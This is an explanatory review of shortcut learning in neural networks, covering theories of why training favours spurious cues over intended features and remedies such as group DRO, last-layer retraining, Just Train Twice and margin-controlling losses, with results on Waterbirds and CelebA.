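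Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned classifier towards it in the large majority of 1,326 tests, including most of those where the classifier had relied more on a competing feature. In the example with Spanish code, asking the model to distinguish code from prose led it to learn that distinction instead of the language. But the shift was not always large enough to change which feature the classifier relied on most, and naming some of the strongest features made the classifier rely on them less. In the larger Qwen3.6 model, naming worked well even for lying.

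The instruction barely helped probes, even though the model read it before the passage. It changed the model's answer but hardly affected the model's internal activations for the passage, which were all the probe could use. A probe can therefore learn the wrong feature even when the same model, fine-tuned with a clear instruction, learns the right one.

According to the experimenter, people chose the study's experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems did most of the work in between and often misunderstood instructions. Nobody reviewed the code in detail. The experimenter thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall account was right at around 80%.

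The biggest concern was the quality of the generated passages, which the experimenter had only spot-checked. If many passages that were supposed to contain a lie contained only a trivial error, lying would appear to have a weaker effect than it does. The passage about the tides makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because the classifier ignored the lies there even though they were obvious.

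## Why training prefers the shortcut

Training only lowers the average loss. In some tasks, the cue adds information that the intended feature lacks, so reaching the lowest training loss requires using it. In others, the intended feature already determines the label. A model could then ignore the cue without raising its loss, but networks often use it anyway.

### When the cue adds information

In the worked example from the section on loss, a model that uses only the intended feature cannot get its training loss below 0.533 nats, while one that also uses the cue can reach 0.265. An optimiser that settled on the intended rule would leave the training loss at least 0.268 nats higher than it could be.

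We can explain this kind of shortcut without any special facts about neural networks. For example, Hongmin Li's condition is for a linear classifier, which switches to the cue when the cue is more reliable than the feature.

In many benchmarks, however, the intended feature determines the label, as the bird's body does in Waterbirds and hair colour does in CelebA. The best predictor for the training data then ignores the cue, has zero loss and remains the best however the cue changes. Sagawa and colleagues' networks still had worst-group accuracies of only 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA.

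### A perfect feature that loses

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced the problem in a model simple enough to analyse. Each example is a list of 300 numbers, and the label is +1 or −1:

- The first number is the cue. It is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label in 90% of training examples.
- The second number is the intended feature, which always equals the label.
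- The other 298 numbers are random noise with a variance of 1.

The model is linear, so its prediction is the sign of a weighted sum of these numbers. A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the rest would give the right answer every time.

The experimenters trained such a model on 1,000 examples by gradient descent on cross-entropy. It labelled all of them correctly, with a final loss of around a billionth. They then tested it on 1,000 new examples in which the cue matched the label only 10% of the time. Its accuracy was under 40%, worse than guessing, and it was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training data. Because the training loss was so small, a stuck optimiser can't explain the poor test accuracy.

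On new examples, accuracy was about 90% when the cue was right and about 30% when it was wrong. The cue was right for only 10% of the test set, so overall accuracy was 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%. If the cue had been right half the time, the same model would have scored about 60%. Following the cue alone would have given 50%, so the model did not rely on it completely.

A rule based only on the cue would have misclassified the roughly 100 conflict examples in the training set. The model memorised them by adjusting its weights on the noise to fit those particular examples, which did not help it classify new ones.

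### Why a large margin favours the cue

The margin of an example is the model's total multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the model's answer is correct. The loss for one example is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the weights larger.

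Many combinations of weights classify all the training examples correctly. Puli and colleagues build on an earlier theorem showing that gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution, up to an overall scale. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights among all the combinations that give every example a margin of at least 1.

The cue's scale gives it an advantage under this criterion. Adding 1 to the margin takes a weight of 1 on the intended feature but only 0.1 on the cue, which is ten times as large. The squared weights are 1 and 0.01. But the cue lowers the margin of conflict examples, so something else has to raise it again.

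With enough noise numbers, a model can fit the conflict examples using only small weights on the noise. Suppose there are 10,000 noise numbers, and 10 of the 1,000 examples are conflict examples. A weight of 0.13 on the cue adds 1.3 to the margin of most examples and subtracts 1.3 from the margins of the conflict examples. Weights on the noise, chosen to match the 10 conflict examples, can add about 2.6 to each of their margins while changing the other margins by only about 0.08 in either direction. Every example then has a margin of at least about 1.

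| Solution | Squared weight on the cue | On the intended feature | On the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended feature only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cue plus memorised noise | 0.017 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.024 |

The second solution's total is about 40 times smaller. It misclassifies nearly every new conflict example, because the noise in those examples is unrelated to the noise it memorised.

Memorising gets easier as the number of noise dimensions, d, increases. The noise weights are built from the conflict examples, so their effect on those examples grows in proportion to d. Their effect on the other examples is a sum of random terms that mostly cancel, so it grows only in proportion to √d.

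### What the theorem assumes

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the cue than on the intended feature under certain conditions. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of conflict examples, d the total number of dimensions and B the scale of the cue. For constants C₁, C₂ and N₀, the conditions are:

- n > N₀
- 0 < k < n/10
- d ≥ C₁ k ln(3n)
- B > C₂ √(d/k)

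With probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the cue then contributes more to the model's total than the feature does. Accuracy on new conflict examples is therefore at most 50%.

The theorem does not give values for its constants, so nobody can use it to check a particular dataset. Even the paper's own experiment is borderline, with about 100 conflict examples out of 1,000, right at the limit of n/10. Since k ln(3n) is about 800, the experiment's 300 dimensions are enough only if C₁ is below about 0.37.

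Several earlier papers attributed shortcut learning to overparameterisation, which means having more adjustable weights than training examples. The experiment is a counterexample because its model has 300 weights and 1,000 training examples. A corollary of the theorem extends this result to larger linear models with fewer weights than examples. Puli and colleagues add that two of the earlier papers studied tasks in which the cue adds information. The best predictor uses the cue in such tasks, so results from them cannot explain why a model would use a cue it does not need.

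This shows that shortcut learning does not require excess parameters, but they may still make it worse, because in a linear model each extra noise dimension adds a weight and makes memorising easier. If the ratio of weights to examples stays fixed, the largest share of conflict examples the corollary allows shrinks as the dataset grows, falling by almost half between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples. For a cue with a fixed agreement rate of, say, 90%, the corollary therefore stops applying once the dataset is large enough.

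The argument depends on the noise. An earlier analysis had a perfect intended feature but no noise dimensions, and concluded that ordinary training learns only that feature. Puli and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing noise. They also report shortcut learning on the same data in a neural network and in a linear model with a penalty on large weights.

### Predictivity and availability

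The cue's only advantage in that experiment was its size. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues studied such advantages more generally in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguishing how reliable a feature is (its predictivity) from how easy it is to extract (its availability). They made a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger number, and less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers.

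Each example in their synthetic data combined a core value and a shortcut value in a list of 100 numbers. The core value was right 90% of the time. The shortcut value was right at most 90% of the time, but it usually added some information, so a good classifier would use it to some extent. The experimenters therefore measured "shortcut bias" as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. Their settings imply that when the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the optimal classifier gives it about 40% as much weight as the core value.

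When the core and shortcut values were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core value and was right 85% of the time, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut.

The same thing happened with images. Each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label with different reliability. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, tended to rely more on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable predictor. This may be one reason networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

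On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how often the background matched it. As matches became more frequent, accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its colour raised that accuracy.

They also derived a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is how far its average for each label lies from zero. Since μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature's amplification is more than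 about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation uses several approximations, including very little spread within each class, and the formula predicts which feature the network favors but not by how much.

For linear networks, the same theory predicts no bias towards the more available feature, and the linear models in the experiments had little. Puli and colleagues did find such a bias in a linear model, probably because their data were different. In the synthetic data of Hermann and colleagues, the classes overlap, so no linear rule classifies every example correctly and a single set of weights has the lowest loss. Making a feature ten times larger just makes its best weight ten times smaller. When a perfect linear rule exists, many sets of weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Which of them training selects then depends on the size of the weights, which depends on the scale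 of each feature.

### Does the cue have to be easier?

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim that a spurious feature harms generalisation only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. They tested this with pairs of small stacked images. The bottom image was the core feature and the top image was the spurious one, and either was enough to determine the label.

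They measured difficulty by prediction depth. At each layer of a network, a simple classifier labels an image from the training images with the most similar internal activations. An image's prediction depth is the layer after which this label stops changing, so easy images have a low depth. They trained ResNet-18 on each pair of datasets, then replaced the top image with black to test how well the network could use the bottom one. The table shows averages over four runs, with mean prediction depths in brackets.

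| Cue (top image) | Core feature (bottom image) | Easier of the two | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | core | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | cue | 50.8% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | core | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | cue | 50.5% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | core | 99.5% |
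| Characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | cue | 68.8% |

Accuracy with the cue present was at least 98.9% in every row. When the cue was harder than the core feature, blacking it out left accuracy almost unchanged, so the black area itself did not disrupt the network. When the cue was easier, blacking it out usually reduced accuracy to chance.

The last row is less clear-cut. The white patch was the easiest feature, but average accuracy stayed well above chance, with a standard deviation of 20 points between runs. So an easier cue does not always replace the core feature completely.

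Difficulty also depends on the model. In another of Murali and colleagues' examples, a white patch appears on the left of even digits and the right of odd ones. A fully connected network learns to use the patch's position. A network whose design ignores position cannot, so the patch is harmless. The design of the convolutional network in the stars-and-moons experiment similarly protected it from the location cue.

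But their experiments covered only cues that added nothing to a perfectly predictive core feature. If the core feature is unreliable, even a hard-to-learn cue can lower the training loss, so training can eventually lead a capable network to learn it. A network can even rely on a cue over the intended feature when the cue is no easier to learn. In Hongmin Li's classifier, for example, the two have the same simple form and differ only in reliability.

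Whether a shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature depends on what "easier" means. Puli and colleagues point out that many accounts of simplicity bias compare a linear feature with a nonlinear one. Their own cue and intended feature are both linear, so neither is simpler in that sense, although the cue is larger and so more available. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) later tried to measure ease of learning and found that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the true labels. There is good evidence that easy cues are dangerous, but a cue that seems hard to learn may still be dangerous too.

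### How an early lead can suppress the signal

A network learns an easier cue faster at first, but that alone does not explain why it fails to catch up on the intended feature later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) traces the whole process in a small network.

Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these numbers alone helps predict the label. The third number is the cue, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise. A network therefore needs a nonlinear rule to use the intended feature, which always determines the label, but only a linear rule to use the cue, which is sometimes wrong.

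The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training adjusts both layers at once by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each update from a batch of examples. Every batch contains new examples, so the network cannot rely on memorising the conflict examples as the linear model did. For each unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar track the part of its weights that responds to the cue and the part that responds to the XOR signal. In this table, η is the size of each training step, θ is the scale of the initial weights, and the lengths leave out constant factors.

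| Phase | Number of steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(ln d / d) / η | Each unit's cue weight takes the same sign as its output weight. |
| Ib | ln(ln d) / η | The cue weights grow exponentially, and the network's answers come to follow the cue. |
| II | (ln d / ln(ln d) + ln(1/θ)) / η | The cue weights grow more slowly, and the signal hardly grows at all. |

The network learns the cue faster because most examples push the cue's weight in the same direction from the start. For the XOR signal, the pushes mostly cancel out unless a unit's weights are already close to the right combination of the first two numbers. Both can grow exponentially in phase Ib, but the signal's initial boost is smaller by a factor of about √d, or 100 if d is 10,000.

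In phase II, the cue's lead actively suppresses learning of the signal. The network already classifies the examples where the cue is right correctly and with a large margin, so they have little effect on the weights. Those examples make up nearly all of the data, so little is left to drive learning of the signal.

Under the main theorem, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the cue is right and to 0 on conflict examples as d increases. This happens even with roughly enough data for the same kind of network to learn XOR when there is no cue. However, the theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/ln d, so the share of conflict examples must shrink towards zero. It also applies only to networks trained for a limited number of steps.

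The requirement on λ comes from phase II. The cue weights stop growing when the network gives the cue's answer a probability of 1 − λ, which is the confidence of the best cue-only predictor. If λ is a fixed number such as 0.1, the weights reach that point and shrink if they overshoot it. Conflict examples still have a large loss at that point, which can let the signal grow.

Evidence that the network eventually learns the signal is preliminary. In simulations with d = 100, ten hidden units and batches of 5,000, the signal stayed suppressed when λ was 0.1, but several units learned it after about 500 steps when λ was larger. In related simulations, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Some units specialised in the signal and others in the cue, which the network never fully unlearned.

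LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a single idealised unit whose cue weight has stopped growing. Its signal grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), and the time it takes to overtake the cue depends on its initial size. This table applies their formula with an initial signal size of 0.001 and the simulations' step size of 0.05.

| Share of conflict examples (λ) | Growth rate of the signal | Steps until it overtakes the cue |
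|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.395 | about 370 |
| 1% | 0.091 | about 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | about 11,400 |

In this idealised case, the cue's dominance is always temporary, but it lasts about 30 times longer with 0.1% conflict examples than with 10%. The step counts are not reliable predictions for a whole network. At λ = 0.1, for instance, the formula gives an early crossing that did not occur in the simulation.

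### Large clusters of similar examples

Lim and colleagues attribute the preference to the number of examples that share the cue. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. In extremely wide networks, the kernel stays fixed during training and can be split into independent patterns called eigenfunctions. Each has a number, its eigenvalue, that sets how fast the network learns it.

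They apply this to a linear network trained with squared loss, the average squared difference between output and label. The data form Gaussian clusters (round clouds of points). In Waterbirds, for example, one cluster might be waterbirds over water and another waterbirds over land. If the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin, patterns that match larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner.

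Large clusters can also keep more influence after training. Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles and all at distance 1 from the origin. The direction of a cluster with a share π of the data then gets a weight of π/(v + π), where v is the average variance within clusters. If v is 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. If v is only 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. With no variance the weights would be equal, which is why Lim and colleagues warn against analyses that assume very tight clusters.

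They use this result to argue that maximising the margin is not the only important cause of shortcut learning. Puli and colleagues had proposed modified losses, discussed in the next section, that stop margins from growing. Lim and colleagues prove that, for their linear network, making the penalty in one of these losses extremely strong leads to the same decision boundary as squared loss. That boundary still favours the larger clusters.

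Both accounts can be right about their own data. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, the intended feature equals the label exactly and there are fewer weights than examples, so the only linear rule with no squared error copies that feature. Training with squared loss would therefore remove the shortcut. When the clusters have some spread, no linear rule fits the labels exactly, and the rule with the lowest loss favours the directions with the most examples. Using the cue then lets a linear model reach a lower loss, even if a more flexible model could do without it.

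Lim and colleagues checked whether the pattern holds in a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. They looked through the network's test predictions to find a "shortcut label" that described its behaviour. The kernel's fastest-learned patterns matched this label more closely than they matched the true labels. Because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by hand to fit the network's predictions, this is weaker evidence than a test of cues specified in advance.

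### Batch size and training noise

Li and colleagues, who defined shortcuts by comparing conflicting pairs of inputs, argue that how training samples data affects which feature the network learns to use. Full-batch training calculates every update from the whole dataset, while mini-batch training uses a small random subset. They model each training example as a player in a game whose strategy is to push the network toward either the core feature or the shortcut. A player's payoff is the reduction in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, and players occasionally switch strategies at random.

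Each player, a training example, gains more when the rest of its batch favours the same feature. In full-batch training, players who favour the core feature therefore gain less as long as most others favour the shortcut. When the data are split at random into small batches, several players who favour the core feature can land in the same batch and determine its update. Li and colleagues prove that when random switching is very rare, all the players in the long run favour the shortcut with full batches and the core feature with mini-batches.

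These theorems need much stronger assumptions than the kernel analysis:

- A core feature determines the label perfectly.
- The network already contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut.
- Each example has only two strategies, which are equally strong and push in unrelated directions.
- The loss is squared loss, and the amounts of training the two parts have received stay within certain limits.

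Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the random groups in the theorem do not correspond exactly to real mini-batches. The theorems do not establish how long the change takes. They note that in practice a network may memorise noise before the core feature becomes dominant, or learn the shortcut so thoroughly that it is hard to reverse.

The experiment used handwritten digits in two classes, with colour matching the class 90% of the time. Full-batch training and training with batches of 128 both reached 100% accuracy on the training data. On new data where colour matched the class equally often, they scored 97.10% and 98.06%. Even if all the errors were on the tenth of examples where colour did not match the class, accuracy on those would be 71% and 81%, so neither network was simply following colour. A difference of less than one point on such data is weak evidence about shortcuts. A more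 direct measure of shortcut bias fell as batches got smaller and rose when random noise was added to the images.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, in which training favors the shortcut even with mini-batches, does not contradict this. Their batches are large and never reuse examples, so each update is close to the average over all possible data, much as in full-batch training. Their training also stops after a limited time, whereas the game has to run indefinitely.

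A larger learning rate (bigger steps) also makes training noisier. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links larger learning rates to less reliance on spurious features in tasks where the core feature is perfectly informative. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and the penalty on large weights changed worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Their best ordinary run reached 72.8% with the larger values, and its loss was about 0.4 on both the conflict examples and the rest. They suggest that instability kept the margins from growing, a different explanation from the one in the game. The CelebA runs changed the learning rate and the penalty together, so we can't tell from them which change helped, or why.

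## Whether a better rule was within reach

When a model's loss is higher than the best achievable, training is at fault only if the same network, data and information could have produced a better rule. Remedies for shortcuts can help test this. If a remedy works, the parts it left unchanged were good enough for a better rule, and the problem was either something the remedy changed or the lack of something it added.

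Many remedies add group labels, which record both an example's class and its cue, such as "waterbird on land". A method may use these labels to train the network or only to tune it, choosing settings such as the learning rate by comparing results on held-out validation data.

### Retraining only the last layer

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies these by weights and adds them up to give each label a score. A network that relies on backgrounds may have no useful features for the bird, or it may have them but give them too little weight.

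Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these possibilities with a simple procedure:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. From the validation data, take every example in the smallest group and an equal number from each of the other groups.
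4. Train a new last layer on the frozen features of these examples, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

They repeated the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights. The method needs group labels only for the validation data, and uses them to train the last layer and tune the penalty.

| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
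|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Both rows use features learned in the same way, without group labels. The network had therefore already learned features for birds and hair colour, but the ordinary last layer gave too much weight to the features for backgrounds and gender.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks trained on versions of the Waterbirds dataset on images of birds against plain grey backgrounds. A network trained on the usual mix of backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. For a network trained only on images where the background matched the bird's habitat, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5% on grey test images, so the other two had learned to recognise the birds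 almost as well.

That last network scored only 75.2% in its worst group on ordinary test images, although its training images contained no background it could link to a label. Unfamiliar backgrounds can cause errors even without a shortcut. All these networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, and many of their bird features may have come from there.

To remove the effect of earlier training, the researchers trained a smaller network from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. Each image had a 0 or a 1 on top as the cue and a harder picture below that always determined the label. To see whether the bottom picture could be recovered from the network's final features, they trained a linear classifier on those features using balanced examples. Blanking out the top half would have been an imperfect test, because an empty space looks more like a 1 than a 0.

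When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. The linear classifier could still identify the bottom picture with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the digit matched in 99% of training images, the classifier came close to the best achievable accuracy for all three kinds of picture. A perfectly reliable, very easy cue can therefore keep a network from learning a hard feature well, and a new last layer cannot fully fix that.

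Texture is another partial exception. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted images raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, far short of the 81% that Geirhos and colleagues reached by training the whole network.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average loss over all examples with the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

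minimise max over g of (average loss in group g)

In practice, Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight and update it throughout training:

1. Calculate the loss on a training example and multiply its group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights change.
2. Rescale the group weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on that example, taking a larger step if its group has a larger weight.

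This requires a group label for every training example, and Sagawa and colleagues also used group labels for tuning. The network does not need them once it is in use.

The new objective does little by itself if the network can memorise its training data. Once the loss on every example is almost zero, the worst group's loss is too, and there is little left to minimise. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images.

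| Settings | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Best found in a wider search | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |

A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example. Ordinary training then leaves the loss high on the rare group, because this raises the average loss only slightly. Group DRO cannot do this, because it minimises the loss of the worst group. The wider search also included a version that adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant. The added term is larger for small groups, which are easier to memorise, so it pushes training to lower their loss further.

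The best Waterbirds result came from the same type of network and the same images as ordinary training. The 56 images of waterbirds on land were therefore enough for the network to learn a much better rule, provided that they were identified during training and the network was kept from memorising them. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%, so someone who expects the same mix of backgrounds in future might reasonably prefer the ordinarily trained network.

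Sampling the groups equally often worked nearly as well as group DRO on the image tasks, scoring 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, where negation words are the cue, it scored 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

### Training twice

Labelling the cue in every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoided this by using a first network's mistakes as a rough guide to the conflict examples:

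1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network on all the data, repeating each listed example a fixed number of times.

The method relies on networks' tendency to learn the cue first. On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 1.2% of the training set and 19.1% of the list, so most of the listed images came from other groups.

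Training twice raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across these and two text datasets, it closed an average of 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

Some of the benefit came from correcting the imbalance between labels. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set, and many of those pictured on water were also on the list. Removing these birds from the list lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, even though their backgrounds match their label.

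Just Train Twice uses no group labels in training, but it does use them to choose the stopping time and the number of repetitions. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images were enough to reach 86.9% worst-group accuracy, but half as many gave 76.0%.

The method failed when it was tuned without group labels. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below their figures for ordinary training tuned with group labels. The worst-group accuracy of a related method, Learning from Failure, dropped further on Waterbirds, from 78.0% to 44.1%.

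### Keeping the margins equal

If training favors shortcuts because it keeps enlarging margins, a different loss might remove that bias without group labels. Puli and colleagues start from the fact that a model can give every example the same margin by using only a feature that always determines the label. A model that relies on a cue gives conflict examples smaller margins than the rest.

In their linear task, requiring equal margins on 1,000 examples gives 1,000 equations for 300 weights. The only solutions put all the weight on the intended feature. They prove that this holds with probability 1 whenever there are fewer weights than examples. With more weights than examples, other solutions are possible, so the proof doesn't cover large networks.

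They propose four losses that fall until the margin reaches a certain size and then rise again. In the table, m is the margin, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and T, u and λ are settings.

| Loss | Formula | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Damped | ln(1 + e^(−m(1 − σ(m/T)))) | about 1.28T |
| Stitched | ln(1 + e^(−m)) up to m = u, then ln(1 + e^(m − 2u)) | u |
| Logarithmic penalty | ln(1 + e^(−m)) + λ ln(1 + m²) | about 2.65 if λ = 0.1 |
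| Squared penalty | ln(1 + e^(−m)) + λm² | about 1.18 if λ = 0.1 |

In the linear task, the damped loss gave nearly perfect accuracy on data with the cue reversed, compared with under 40% for ordinary training. The gains were smaller on real images. With group labels for tuning, the four losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% under ordinary training to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA.

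Just Train Twice scored 71.7% and 75.2% in the same experiments. The Waterbirds figure is 15 points below the one Liu and colleagues reported, so results for a method can depend heavily on who runs it.

The argument for equal margins requires a feature that determines the label. In the worked example from the section on loss, the intended feature is wrong on 22.5% of examples, so a model that uses only this feature has negative margins on them. Lim and colleagues' result about large clusters is another reason not to expect these losses to remove every shortcut.

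### When the data cannot identify the better rule

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, prove that no learning algorithm can always avoid shortcuts using only examples and their labels. For any algorithm, there is a family of settings with these properties:

- The settings differ only in how the cue relates to the label.
- One predictor is 90% accurate in all of them.
- Given training data from one setting, the algorithm cannot do better than 50% in some other setting.

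The proof uses two inputs, A and B, each +1 or −1, and two equally common labels. In world 1, A is the intended feature and matches the label 90% of the time in every setting. B is the cue, and how often it matches the label varies between settings. In world 2, A and B swap roles.

If the cue also matches the label 90% of the time in the training setting, and its errors are independent of the intended feature's, the two worlds produce the same distribution of training data. No algorithm can determine from the data which world produced them, however many examples it receives.

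There are 16 ways to assign a label to each of the four combinations of A and B. The next table shows the accuracy of four of these rules when the cue is always wrong and when it is always right.

| Rule | World 1, cue wrong | World 1, cue right | World 2, cue wrong | World 2, cue right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 90% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Follow B | 0% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Answer +1 only if both are +1 | 45% | 95% | 45% | 95% |
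| Always answer +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Of the 16 rules, only "follow A" beats 50% in both settings of world 1, but it gets everything wrong in one setting of world 2. An algorithm that chooses "follow A" will therefore fail if the data came from world 2, and one that chooses any other rule will do no better than chance in at least one setting if the data came from world 1.

The successes on Waterbirds and CelebA are consistent with this, because those methods used more information than examples and labels. Group DRO and last-layer retraining receive group labels, which here would show whether A or B is the cue. Just Train Twice assumes that a network's early mistakes come from following the cue, and it also uses group labels for tuning. In the two worlds, A and B are equally easy to learn, so early mistakes would not show which is the cue.

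The margin-controlling losses are based on the assumption that some feature determines the label, but A and B are each wrong 10% of the time. Another way to supply the missing information is to name the wanted feature in a prompt, as in the experiment with 37 text features.

The theorem also shows only that each algorithm has a bad family of settings. In real images, the cue and the intended feature usually differ in ways that an algorithm can exploit, so an assumption such as "the cue is easier to learn" may be right often enough to help, but the training data cannot confirm it.

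The theorem changes how a relative failure should be judged. A model that follows B in world 1 may do far worse than the intended rule, but its training data gave no reason to choose A. The designers could have provided one by collecting data from a second setting or by specifying which input to trust.

*Nuisances via Negativa* also tests a different kind of knowledge, about what the intended feature looks like. The researchers cut bird photographs into small squares and shuffled the squares, which destroys most of the bird's shape but keeps much of the background. A network trained on the shuffled pictures has to rely mainly on the background, so its mistakes identify the conflict examples more reliably.

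Using this network as the first stage of Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.5% to 89.0%. Adding random noise to the pictures, which does not target the bird's shape, resulted in a worst-group accuracy of only 71.0%. All of these versions still used group labels for tuning.

The same idea helped detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The link between image source and diagnosis in the training data was reversed in the test data. Ordinary training scored 65.3%. Another method first trained a model on images with the central region, including the heart, masked out. This method scored 78.7%, close to the 81.7% of a version that was given each image's source.

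### Results without any cue labels

The strictest comparisons allow no group labels, even for tuning. Researchers instead choose settings by accuracy on each class, for example by maximising accuracy on the class where the model does worst. Besides Puli and colleagues' experiments on margins, two recent papers compare several remedies this way, and each proposes a new one.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for directions in a network's features that lead it to give the same answer to images from different classes. It then retrains the last layer so that these directions no longer predict the correct label. Both steps use data from half of the validation set.

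Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) propose a method called MARLA in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. They set aside 20% of the training data and give more weight to examples whose correct label the network considers unlikely. They find the few directions in which the features of these examples vary most, and learn a correction to the network's scores that can use only those directions.

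The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and then CelebA. It also includes the method from *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), which retrains the last layer with more weight on held-out examples with high loss.

| Method | Puli and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Gourabathina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% / 57.5% | 80.3% / 45.6% | 69.1% / 57.6% |
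| Just Train Twice | 71.7% / 53.3% | 86.7% / 40.6% | 71.2% / 48.3% |
| Margin-controlling losses | 74.5–78.7% / 70.3–76.7% | – | – |
| Last-layer retraining, no group labels | – | 90.3% / 72.2% | 89.0% / 73.7% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | – | 88.7% / 77.8% | – |
| The paper's own new method | (the margin losses above) | 90.8% / 83.4% | 90.1% / 82.8% |

Comparisons are safer within a column than between columns, since even ordinary training differs by 11 points on Waterbirds.

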